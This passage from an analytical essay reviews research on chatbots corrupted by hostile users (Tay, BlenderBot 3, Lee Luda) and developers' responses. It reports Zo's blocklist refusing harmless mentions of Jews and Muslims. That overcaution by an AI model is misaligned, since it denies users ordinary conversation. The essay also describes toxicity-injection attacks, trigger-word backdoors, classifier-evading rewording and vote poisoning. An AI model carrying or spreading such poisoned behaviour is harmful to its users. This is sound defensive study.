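| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

The first column covers more than atrocity denial. Some events are not atrocities, and the judges could also mark a text down for softening the facts or treating both accounts as equally valid. One model, asked to write a museum label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded, described a dam breach that never happened. Galactica's users had complained about the same kind of fabrication. The judges also differed considerably, with one putting GPT-4.1-mini's rate at 8 percent and another at 28 percent.

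The second column measures whether a model follows instructions more than whether it endorses the false history. A teacher might ask for an example of propaganda to discuss in class, and a model that provides one doesn't necessarily have the history wrong. But someone who wants to spread the false version would get the same text. Galactica produced its article on crushed glass in much the same way, in response to a request.

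All five were small or medium-sized models. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) tested better-known ones between August and October 2025. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 conversations, assessed by people and by AI. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists overall scores of 80 out of 100 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok.

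To do well on this test, a model had to recognise a hateful claim and argue against it rather than just change the subject. The models handled Holocaust denial and old stereotypes about Jewish control of the media better than other extremist material. They did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, where some supplied arguments for a hateful theory with no warning or rebuttal. Models seem to recognise a false claim more easily when asked whether it is true than when it is part of a document they have to work on, and Ortu and colleagues' results fit that pattern.

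The overall scores also include how models dealt with anti-Zionism, and people disagree about which criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, so the scores don't rank models on Holocaust denial specifically. The Forward reports that in a separate ADL test, 14 percent of open-source models produced material supporting Holocaust denial on request. That is far below the 81 to 97 percent in the table above, perhaps because developers have trained their models to refuse this particular request, while many of the other 500 events are much less familiar.

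ADL warned that its results might already have changed by the time it published them in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers' reports on the most advanced models rarely include results from tests of responsible AI, a category that covers safety and fairness.

### Real users, long conversations and other languages

None of these tests shows how often a chatbot misbehaves in normal use, because that depends on what people write to it. Estimates cited by Dinan and colleagues put the abusive share of users' messages between 5 and 30 percent. If the rest were pleasant small talk, about 4 percent of the larger BlenderBot's replies would be flagged at the lower figure and 10 percent at the higher one. The prompts are also often artificial. Si and colleagues used comments written for other people on a forum, and Ortu and colleagues used prompts written by a language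 model.

Testing one message at a time also misses the effect of persistence. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15 percent, probably because the workers were learning what worked on that chatbot. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) put 17 newer models under sustained pressure and recorded how soon they gave in to the user's view. The models still commonly gave in, though larger models and those trained to reason held out better. Alignment tuning, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, made the problem worse.

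Dinan and colleagues used only English, and most of the judgments came from people in the United States. They warn that even in English, some classifiers are up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author is African American. Differences between languages can be even larger. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what three older chatbots wrote about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. When Google's Bard was asked about particular atrocities against Poles, over 80 percent of its answers in English included a moral judgment, but only about a quarter as many did in Russian.

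This matters even for Holocaust denial, which models handled relatively well in ADL's test. Swindle reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* that France opened an investigation of Grok in November 2025 after the chatbot produced Holocaust denial in French.

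## Experiments on chatbots that learn from hostile users

The chatbots in those tests stayed the same however badly people treated them. In the usual story about Tay, the chatbot changed because a minority of hostile users supposedly taught it hateful opinions, which it then repeated to everyone else. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun Tay, but researchers have built systems that learn from users and exposed them to hostile users.

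### A simulated attack

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, simulated a developer who releases a chatbot and then retrains it on its conversations. They used a 400-million-parameter version of the first BlenderBot and a smaller chatbot, DD-BART, which they had fine-tuned on about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for English learners. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and software that wrote toxic messages played the hostile ones.

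Each chatbot held 24,000 conversations of ten messages. Weeks and colleagues then retrained it on the users' messages but not its own, so that it wouldn't reinforce its own mistakes. Learning from users' messages gives hostile users a lot of influence. If the chatbot says "I went hiking on Sunday" and a user answers with an insult, the insult becomes an example of how to reply to a remark about hiking.

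Weeks and colleagues varied the share of conversations that contained toxic messages, from none to 40 percent. They did not model the share of users who were hostile, and one person with enough software could account for a tenth of a chatbot's conversations. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies after retraining. It covers the version of the attack that usually did the most damage, in which the toxic messages fitted the conversation.

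| Conversations with toxic messages (%) | DD-BART, replying to harmless messages | BlenderBot, replying to harmless messages | DD-BART, replying to toxic messages | BlenderBot, replying to toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| 30 | 22.0 | 7.6 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| 40 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 66.5 | 42.9 |

A minority of users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from its conversations, but ordinary users may take a while to notice. When 1 percent of conversations were toxic, BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to about one harmless message in 500 and to about one toxic message in 20. BlenderBot resisted corruption better than DD-BART when users were polite, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

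The right-hand columns are close to a worst case, since the toxic test messages came from Reddit threads in which a real person had replied with abuse. But they may undercount toxic replies, because the classifier found only about two thirds of the toxic messages in a separate test. It would also have missed polite agreement with a hateful message, which *Optimus* (2025), a later study of toxic training data, treats as a separate type of toxicity.

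Weeks and colleagues also tried to make the chatbots turn toxic only when a particular word appeared. Such a chatbot would behave well in ordinary testing. The attack was harder to carry out on chatbots than on programs that classify text. It worked well on BlenderBot only with repetitive messages, which a developer could spot more easily.

### Filtering the conversations

The obvious defence is to remove toxic messages before retraining. Weeks and colleagues tested several versions of this defence when 30 percent of conversations were toxic. They then repeated the tests with disguised messages, reworded until a different classifier no longer recognised them as toxic. The table shows the percentage of replies to toxic messages that were themselves toxic.

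| Defence | DD-BART | DD-BART, disguised attack | BlenderBot | BlenderBot, disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.8 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Own classifier filters the training text | 5.9 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| Google's Perspective filters the training text | 10.9 | 31.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Own classifier filters the training text and the replies | 5.4 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Model learns which training replies are toxic | 6.6 | 33.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 |

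The filters look excellent against the undisguised attack, but the test favored Weeks and colleagues' own classifier because they had also used it to select the most toxic messages for the attack and to count the toxic replies. A real developer wouldn't know in advance what kind of abuse to expect. When Weeks and colleagues trained a classifier only on insults, the share of toxic messages it caught fell from about 96 percent to between 60 and 70 percent.

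Perspective is a fairer test, and it did worse against the undisguised attack. It caught only 17 percent of the toxic messages at its recommended setting, so Weeks and colleagues made it stricter before using it in the comparison.

All these filters judge messages without considering who wrote them.

### Working out which users to trust

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta tested the company's plan to judge users by their whole history. They imagined users who submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, so that a program can learn the difference. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who in the main version gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. Each user supplied about ten messages, and there were 200 in total.

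The program isn't told who the trolls are. The most successful method works them out as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several groups. Train a classifier on all the groups but one and have it predict the labels in the remaining group. Repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each user, count how often the user's labels disagree with the predictions.
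3. Throw out everything from users who disagree too often.
4. From the remaining users, throw out only the individual labels that disagree.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

A classifier that has learned partly from trolls can still detect them. Even when half the users are trolling, 60 percent of the labels are correct, so the early classifiers are right more often than wrong.

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method, which gives each label a trust score:

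trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight each gets. The program discards labels that score below a cutoff.

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply that is hateful but contains no rude words. Seven rate it bad and three rate it good. The classifier is fooled as well and gives "good" a probability of 60 percent. A method that considered only this reply would keep the three wrong ratings and discard the seven right ones. But suppose two of the three are trolls, whose other ratings average 0.2, while the third is an honest person who pressed the wrong button. With α and the cutoff both at 0.5, the scores are:

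| Raters | Rating | f | g | Trust | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest people | Bad | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | Yes |
| One honest person who slipped | Good | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Two trolls | Good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | No |

The program now learns from seven ratings against one. It can't detect the honest mistake, and it would also miss a patient troll who lied only about hateful replies and rated everything else correctly.

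The next table gives the final classifier's error rate, which would be about 50 percent with random guessing. "Gaslight trolls" submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label all of them safe.

| Method | Helpers only (%) | Ordinary trolls (%) | Gaslight trolls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
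| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Trust score | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Remove every false label, using the right answers | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method performed fairly close to what would be possible with perfect knowledge. It caught 83 percent of the trolls' false labels, but nearly half of the data it discarded was good. Removing whole users worked less well on its own because even trolls labelled some messages correctly.

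Every filter in the table made the classifier worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' messages. They consider this kind of troll realistic, and it resembles a BlenderBot 3 user who makes a politely worded racist remark and is happy with a friendly reply.

Ju and colleagues then tried the trust score on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. It was better at finding poor messages than a method that judged each message alone. These users had not labelled their messages, so an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. The test therefore supports the idea that bad messages tend to come from the same people, but it doesn't establish that the method can catch people who lie when they rate replies.

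### BlenderBot 3x

Meta had much more data after the BlenderBot 3 demo had run for a few months. It later released 353,000 conversations containing about 6.2 million messages, along with some 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues believed this was the first public data of its kind and about ten times larger than existing releases. Users had agreed not to mention personal information, and Meta also ran software to remove identifying details.

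In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate everything users had written to the demo, including the abuse. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the Tay story with real users. A classifier that predicts whether people would approve of a reply rated 79.0 percent of the model's replies good, a modest drop from 82.9 percent without the users' messages. The score measures general quality, though, and the paper doesn't report whether this version became more hateful.

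Xu and colleagues had built that classifier, which they call a reward model, because most replies had no feedback. They first trained it on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and its predictions matched paid raters' judgments 80.7 percent of the time. Using one of Ju and colleagues' methods to remove votes from unreliable users raised this only to 82.0 percent. Training it instead on about 23,000 messages judged by paid raters gave 88.8 percent, and combining the two datasets gave 89.2 percent.

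Paid raters' judgments of just 1,931 messages produced better results than all the public votes. The test favored the paid raters because other paid raters supplied its correct answers. Still, Meta seems to have gained more from the public's conversations than from their votes.

To make BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used the reward model and an updated safety classifier to sort the chatbot's old replies into good and bad. They discarded supposedly good replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. They then trained the full-size model to imitate the good replies and applied a method called Cringe loss to the bad ones. Cringe loss compares each word of a bad reply with another word the model was likely to produce, and makes the bad reply's word less probable. They had the retrained model write new replies, sorted those the same way, and repeated the training, for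 three rounds in all.

Paid raters compared the results. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category.

| | BlenderBot 3 | After one round | After two rounds | BlenderBot 3x (three rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Inappropriate | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Off topic | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Nonsensical | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The improvement in quality is convincing. The safety result is weaker, since the raters judged replies from only 213 conversations, all of which the researchers had classed as safe. Xu and colleagues also put both models on the public website and collected 957 conversations. Users marked 0.07 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies as inappropriate and 0.15 percent of BlenderBot 3's. If each model had half the conversations, with about 12 replies per conversation, users flagged roughly four replies from BlenderBot 3x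 and nine from BlenderBot 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tests with hostile conversations used the 3-billion-parameter model. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2 percent of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8 percent after it learned from good and bad replies. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model labeled some unsafe replies as good, and that it scored replies on many qualities besides safety.

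The researchers had more success when they trained the model to change the subject in unsafe conversations and stay on it in safe ones. This raised the figure to 99.6 percent, although they used the same classifier to pick the unsafe examples and to score the test. In an earlier attempt, they had taught the model a single stock sentence for changing the subject. It used the sentence far too often, and only 39.7 percent of its replies passed the reward model.

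Meta trained the full-size BlenderBot 3x mainly on good and bad replies, and raters did not test it in hostile conversations. The paper's claim that BlenderBot 3x is safer "in challenging situations" therefore has less support than the claim that people prefer it.

### Real trolls and simulated ones

BlenderBot 3's hostile users were less persistent than the simulated ones. In the conversations that Weeks and colleagues attacked, the simulated users wrote toxic messages at every opportunity. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial, raters considered only 23 percent of users' messages inappropriate and 45.5 percent good. Across all conversations, 10.3 percent of users' messages were inappropriate, so the 10 percent row of the first table is probably the closest match to BlenderBot 3.

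The hostile users' votes were also more honest than Ju and colleagues had assumed. Raters thought 80.9 percent of the replies that hostile users liked were good, compared with 91.7 percent for other users. Trolls who wanted to teach the chatbot bad habits would have liked the bad replies, so most of these users apparently wanted to provoke BlenderBot 3 and had little interest in training it. Retraining took months, so corrupting the chatbot brought no quick reward, whereas a Tay user who typed "repeat after me" could get a screenshot almost immediately.

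The amount of hostility also depends on how people hear about a chatbot. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in the small trial that Meta advertised before the launch. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. In LIGHT, a role-playing game by some of the same researchers, most users behaved well when they received a score for staying in character.

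BlenderBot 3's users are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on a model's replies. After training on votes from a few hundred interactions, the model repeated false claims and wrote insecure code in conversations with other people too. Its general abilities barely declined, so a developer running the usual tests might notice nothing.

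Ju and colleagues' methods might not help much in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, where one of the subjects was a fictional animal. The methods depend on the classifier's output conflicting with the troll's claims, which can't easily happen for a made-up animal.

It is less clear that one person could do this to a large service. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, or 10 percent. Among the 94,000 votes from BlenderBot 3's users, 200 would be about 0.2 percent. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. If that is wrong, honest votes should protect a popular chatbot fairly well.

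*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a weaker effect, also with 10 percent of the examples poisoned. The attack, meant to make models express a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up, succeeded 30 percent of the time with one model and 7 percent with another. The poisoned examples came from a dataset a developer had chosen to use, and the experiment did not involve user votes.

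### Whether this happened to Tay

Weeks and colleagues describe Tay as a real case of the attack they simulated. They cite Peter Lee's apology, which does not establish whether Tay was one.

The experiments by Weeks and colleagues make the usual account, that Tay learned from hostile users, plausible. They needed only 60,000 exchanges for each round of training, and Tay posted more than 90,000 tweets, so there would have been enough material. But Microsoft would have had to retrain Tay during its 16 hours online or build it to learn immediately, and there is no public evidence that it did either.

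The replies that trolls posted don't show whether a chatbot learned to be offensive from hostile users. A chatbot corrupted by a small minority of users gives offensive replies mostly to abusive messages, but so did the chatbots that Dinan and colleagues tested, which learned nothing from their users. Offensive answers to innocent questions, such as the one about Ricky Gervais, would be better evidence if there were enough of them. After Weeks and colleagues retrained BlenderBot on conversations with no toxic messages added, it still gave two toxic replies to 5,000 harmless messages. At that rate, a bot that posted 90,000 replies to harmless messages would produce about 36 toxic ones without any hostile users.

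A proper test sends the same messages to two copies of a chatbot, only one of which learns. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four recent language models in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* and found that learning during a conversation made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the effect ended with the session.

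## Studies of whom users, press and researchers held responsible

Many people who read Tay's tweets in March 2016 had a view about who had made it racist, though they could not run a controlled test of whether it was learning. Researchers have since studied reactions to all four systems, but they asked different questions.

### Tay as victim and as threat

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets by different users, posted with one of three Tay hashtags between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared notes to find what each had overlooked. This kind of research tries to describe how people experience something, not to measure how common an opinion is.

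They found two themes. In one, Tay was a victim, a naive program that Twitter users had corrupted. One user saw no reason for Microsoft to apologise, since Tay "just held up a mirror" to what people find funny. Others blamed millennials, the generation Tay was imitating. In the other theme, Tay was a threat. These users joked or worried about the Terminator films, and some suspected that Tay was studying human weaknesses to control people.

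People on Twitter also complained that Microsoft had designed the bot badly, which doesn't fit well under either theme. Zoe Quinn, the game developer whom Tay had insulted, tweeted that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have "failed". Neff and Nagy quote Quinn in their history of the incident, but they sampled tweets about Tay's actions and personality, so they were less likely to include tweets that only criticised Microsoft's engineers.

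The paper gives no count for either theme, and the two overlap. Comparisons between Tay and Donald Trump fall under the victim theme, but a tweet predicting an "AI Trump" is among the examples of Tay as a threat. The study shows that people held both views, but not which was more common.

Neff and Nagy attribute Tay's tweets to "symbiotic agency", meaning that people and software produced them together. They argue that the same code worked well in China as XiaoIce but produced racist tweets in the United States as Tay, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how much code the two bots shared. The tweets that users dictated to Tay are a better example, because the users supplied the words and the software published them. But the concept doesn't establish who should have prevented the tweets.

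### How the press assigned blame

Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, counted who was blamed in 56 news stories from 13 online outlets with a following in Spain, including El País, The Guardian and The Verge. Three people classified each story by its main angle, and they agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect). They also recorded the causes each story gave, the party it held responsible and the party it presented as harmed.

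| | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| **Responsible:** Twitter users | 40% |
| **Responsible:** Microsoft | 17% |
| **Cause:** an organised attack | About a third |
| **Cause:** interaction between people and the software | 18% |
| **Cause:** a fault in the machine learning code | 14% |
| **Harmed:** Tay | 33% |
| **Harmed:** women, or ethnic and religious groups | 12% |
| **Harmed:** Microsoft | 5% |

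About 22 news stories blamed users for Tay's output, and nine or ten blamed Microsoft. Reporters presented Tay as the victim nearly three times as often as they did the people it had insulted, and some called it a "baby robot".

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. By their count, a third of the stories explained the incident as an orchestrated attack, as the company's apology had, and 21 percent repeated remarks that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made at its annual conference. But they overstate the case in places, such as when they write that most stories gave the attack explanation.

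Reporters could also have agreed with Microsoft because they had seen the 4chan posts themselves. Comparing stories from before and after the apology of 25 March could help test this. But according to the paper, the sample runs from April to November 2016, which would leave out the launch week. Those dates may be a mistake, since the paper also gives the launch day as a Saturday when it was a Wednesday.

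In assigning blame, the paper distinguishes responsibility from accountability. It holds that everyone who contributed to Tay's behaviour shares responsibility for it, and that users are answerable for the messages they wrote. Only Microsoft, in its view, is accountable for Tay's messages, which means explaining what happened and taking on duties to prevent it in future. The press covered the apology but said little about those duties.

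Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also discuss the "responsibility gap" that Matthias described in 2004. He argued that it is unfair to hold the operators of a learning machine responsible for what it does if they can't predict it. This is a serious argument about some machines, but it hardly excuses Microsoft, since "repeat after me" was entirely predictable.

Bryson credited Microsoft with taking responsibility for its mistake and contrasted the company with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots. Veale had told a symposium that anyone who thought he was responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Bryson answered that moral agency is a tiny subset of agency, and that a bot can act in the world without being something we can sensibly blame, so responsibility falls on its maker.

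### Lee Luda: harassment, discrimination and privacy

No survey seems to have asked Luda's users whom they blamed. The best evidence of how they treated Luda is the 639 forum screenshots that Cho and colleagues collected from the first week of January 2021. They sorted the conversations by type and used the post titles to judge what each user was trying to find out.

In 72 cases the user was testing Luda's opinions on social issues, in 64 trying to date it or make it submissive, and in 54 testing how it responded to hate speech or sexual harassment. Only 21 users (3 percent) sought private information such as addresses and account numbers. Others got some by accident, for instance when they mentioned ordering chicken and Luda sent an address. Users who had sought such details sometimes posted the result as though Luda had given them away willingly.

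The screenshots stop on 8 January, just before the origin of Luda's sentences became a scandal, so the 3 percent doesn't mean people cared little about privacy. On 10 January Choi reported that online calls to suspend the service were growing now that people knew about the KakaoTalk messages.

In Choi and Hong's count of news articles, more were mainly about the private messages than about either discrimination or sexual harassment, though those two topics together accounted for more articles than privacy did. The count covers only five days, and it reflects what editors chose to print, which isn't quite the same as what readers objected to.

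The change of topic probably shifted the blame too. Users were the obvious culprits in a story about sexual harassment of a chatbot, but they could not be blamed for what Scatter Lab had done with their private messages. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* also traces the hateful replies to those messages, so the company's choice of data led to both complaints.

The Korean case study *Questioning Anthropomorphism as an AI Techno-myth* criticises the habit of treating Luda as a person. It argues that this separates the engineering from the culture around it and makes the technology look neutral. Newspapers that felt sorry for Tay showed the same habit. In Luda's case, the effect may not have been all bad. People took the harassment seriously partly because they pictured a young woman as its target, though picturing her may also have distracted them from the company that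 created her.

### Forty people try BlenderBot 3

*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* is Meta's own study of how people experienced BlenderBot 3 (HCI stands for human-computer interaction). Meta recruited 40 people in the United States instead of studying visitors to the public demo, and chose them to vary in gender, location, ethnicity and familiarity with technology. It paid each of them $100 for a 90-minute session. They chatted with BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire and then answered interview questions.

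Some participants were confused about what the chatbot could do. The word "chatbot" suggested customer service, although the system was built for small talk. One participant would have preferred a name like "Buddy".

The study looked at system notices that participants saw inside the chat, either on how to find out why the chatbot had written something or when a safety classifier had stopped an unsafe topic. Participants liked these notices, and one compared them to a game console explaining its controls. They seem to have had no trouble telling the notices from the chatbot's replies, but we don't know whether a warning made anybody trust those replies less. The study also doesn't report whether anyone understood the warnings in the public website's terms, or the box for keeping a conversation out of Meta's collection.

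Of the 40 participants, 20 also saw a simple abstract face next to the chat. They rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 in the group without the face, although most participants did not think the face had affected them. Emotional awareness was the only clear difference among 13 comparisons. A difference in how engaging the conversation seemed was borderline and, with that many comparisons, could easily be luck.

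Meta's researchers recommended subtle human touches of this kind and advised against the word "bot". That advice is in some tension with the criticism of Tay's and Luda's personas. If a face makes people credit a program with feelings, it may also make them blame or pity the program when they should be scrutinizing the company. The system notices probably have the opposite effect, since they remind users that people designed the program.

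The interviews help to explain why users flagged so few bad replies. Participants rated their willingness to give feedback at an average of 3.6 out of 5 without the face and 4.1 with it, but one said they were "into" the chat and wouldn't evaluate it until afterwards. Figures from Xu and colleagues imply that users of the public demo rated only about 4.5 percent of replies as good or bad, and about 3 percent in adversarial conversations.

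These results don't show whom people would have blamed for an antisemitic reply. The questionnaire had no question about blame, and the participants had little to complain about, since they gave BlenderBot 3 close to the lowest possible score for offensiveness. If each participant received 12 replies, the whole group would have seen about three inappropriate ones at the rate Xu and colleagues found in standard conversations.

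### What Meta promised about Galactica

In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) critically interpreted the model's technical paper, its website and public statements by Meta's staff. They did not sample users or news stories. They attribute the demo's failure to the gap between Meta's promotion and the model's "abysmal outputs".

Galactica's website said the model was meant to solve information overload, and Yann LeCun tweeted that it could generate a paper with references, formulas "and everything". But the website also listed three limitations: the model might hallucinate, it favoured well-known material, and it sounded very confident. The site's filter refused requests about queer theory and critical race theory, which Chartier-Edwards and colleagues take to imply a judgment about what counts as science.

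They also look for causes inside Meta, which froze hiring in May 2022 and then reorganised its AI division. Its responsible AI team lost almost half its staff between 2021 and 2022. They suggest this may be why nobody anticipated the problems, but have no evidence that a larger team would have reviewed Galactica or stopped it.

Their comparison with BlenderBot 3 is more useful. Meta had documented that system's limitations in more detail and claimed less for it, and they think this kept its performance from falling as far short of what was promised. I find this fairly convincing, since people told to expect offensive replies have less reason to feel misled when they get one. But Galactica's faults were also far easier to find. More modest claims on its website would have made the invented references less embarrassing, but Galactica would have produced them just as often.

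The other two arguments in the article are about science more than blame. One is that language models can't make strong abductions, meaning leaps from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. This is a philosophical claim that doesn't rest on an experiment with Galactica. The other is that a tool that selects what scientists read could deprive them of lucky discoveries, even if every reference were real.

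### Mechanism, promises and excuses

Blame only partly followed how each system came to produce its text. Reporters more often blamed Tay's users than asked who at Microsoft had put "repeat after me" into it. Coverage of Luda came closer to the cause, since it came to centre on the sentences Scatter Lab had supplied. But the anger was about whose messages they were, and newspapers kept reporting that users had taught Luda to hate. Galactica's critics understood that it predicted its citations, but much of their anger was about Meta presenting such a system as a source of knowledge.

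Blaming users may have worked for Microsoft, but it did not work for Meta. Users did attack Tay, whereas LeCun's complaint about misuse did not fit Galactica's scientific critics. Scatter Lab insisted it had done nothing illegal, but the news still covered the private messages. A company's promises before launch may matter more than its excuses afterwards, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one critical essay about one system.

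These studies can't really be combined, because a count of news stories in 2016 and an interpretation of Meta's publicity in 2025 differ in far more than the chatbot. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing everyone the same hateful reply, but telling some people that a user had dictated it and others that it came from the company's database. Within each group, some people would see the company apologise and others would see it blame its users.

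## What the developers changed in their next systems

The next system a company releases is better evidence of what it has learned than an apology, which is easy to make. Outsiders usually can't check claims about internal testing, but they can see who may use a chatbot, what it refuses to discuss and how it answers difficult messages.

### Zo's forbidden topics

A few months after Tay, Microsoft released Zo, another English-language chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl. BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that Zo would not discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter or whether Donald Trump was racist. Zo turned down politics four times, then suggested the inventor of the first pickle when the reporter asked what it would like to talk about.

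After Tay's failure, Azeem Azhar suggested stock answers for words such as "Holocaust", but Microsoft went much further with Zo. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations in which Zo answered any mention of Jews, Muslims, Arabs or the Middle East with a canned refusal, whatever else the message contained. When the writer told Zo, "I get bullied sometimes," it sympathised and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", it said it had no interest in chatting about religion.

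The two messages differ only in those last three words, so the mention of being Muslim must have caused the refusal. Zo chatted readily about going to church on Sunday but dismissed a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah. Microsoft declined to explain why. It most likely blocked words connected with Jews and Muslims because Tay's attackers had been obsessed with both groups. As a result, Jewish and Muslim teenagers could not mention their religion to Zo as Christian teenagers could.

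Zo had held over 100 million conversations by then, according to Microsoft. If one in 1,000 included a harmless mention of a blocked subject, the filter would have spoiled over 100,000 of them. Few of these would have made the news, because a chatbot refusing to discuss a subject is much less newsworthy than one praising Hitler.

The filter also let some offensive remarks through. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to ignore religion. The filter may have mainly checked what users wrote, so a question with no blocked word would have passed, and Zo could then have mentioned religion in its reply. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

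After Quartz asked Microsoft about the refusals, Zo became slightly less strict. It changed the subject when somebody mentioned Jews or Arabs, but still left the conversation if the user persisted. Microsoft could evidently adjust the behaviour and had chosen the earlier setting.

### What a list of words removes

In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) criticise blocklists in general. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism came partly from inside the company. They explain that many Twitter bots used a free filter that discards a tweet if any part of any word matches an entry on its list. The filter blocked "Pakistan" and "homogenous" because each begins with a short slur. Its creator said he was willing to lose such words to miss fewer slurs.

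A word list that blocks "Pakistan" is reasonable for a bot that posts random jokes, since nobody will notice the missing ones, but it is a poor choice for a chatbot because some users come from Pakistan and may mention it. Schlesinger and colleagues add that removing a word does not remove racism. Luda's conversation about feminism similarly got past a word list.

Their own example from Zo has a different cause. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked what it thought. It replied "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the south-eastern United States. The filter had blocked nothing. Zo had apparently connected the word "tribe" with the name of a tribe, and even a perfect blocklist would not have prevented the reply. They also found that Zo recognised many white electronic musicians but few Black hip-hop artists.

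Schlesinger and colleagues would rather train chatbots on varied, respectful conversations about race than forbid the subject. They also imagine networks of specialised chatbots that could pass conversations to one another. They tested neither idea, and collecting the conversations would be expensive, but developers have since used methods similar to the first. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on conversations in which a speaker recovers after saying something offensive, and developers now routinely train models on examples of good answers to difficult messages.

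Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, protected its bots by limiting what users could teach them. Its chief executive told Quartz that a bot could remember details within one conversation, but a person had to approve anything it would repeat to everyone. She said 4chan users had repeatedly tried and failed to corrupt Mitsuku, the company's best-known chatbot. This is the company's own account, but the method should work against trolls who want to change what other users see. It would not have stopped users from telling Tay to "repeat after me", because that feature did not depend on learning.

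### Microsoft's guidelines of 2018

In November 2018, Microsoft published *Responsible bots* (2018), a set of ten guidelines for chatbot developers. Their stated aim is a bot that "builds trust in the company and service" it represents. Lili Cheng, who ran Microsoft's work on conversational AI, announced the guidelines (Microsoft, 2018). She credited lessons from Zo and from Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana, but did not mention Tay.

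Tay's influence is still easy to see. Cheng told developers to think about how people might abuse a bot and to prevent it from the start of the design. She also said that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. Microsoft's undated training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* recommends filtering both what users write and what the bot replies, giving users a way to report misuse, and never leaving moderation entirely to bots. It also advises developers to make filters err "on the side of caution" and to avoid controversial topics as far as possible.

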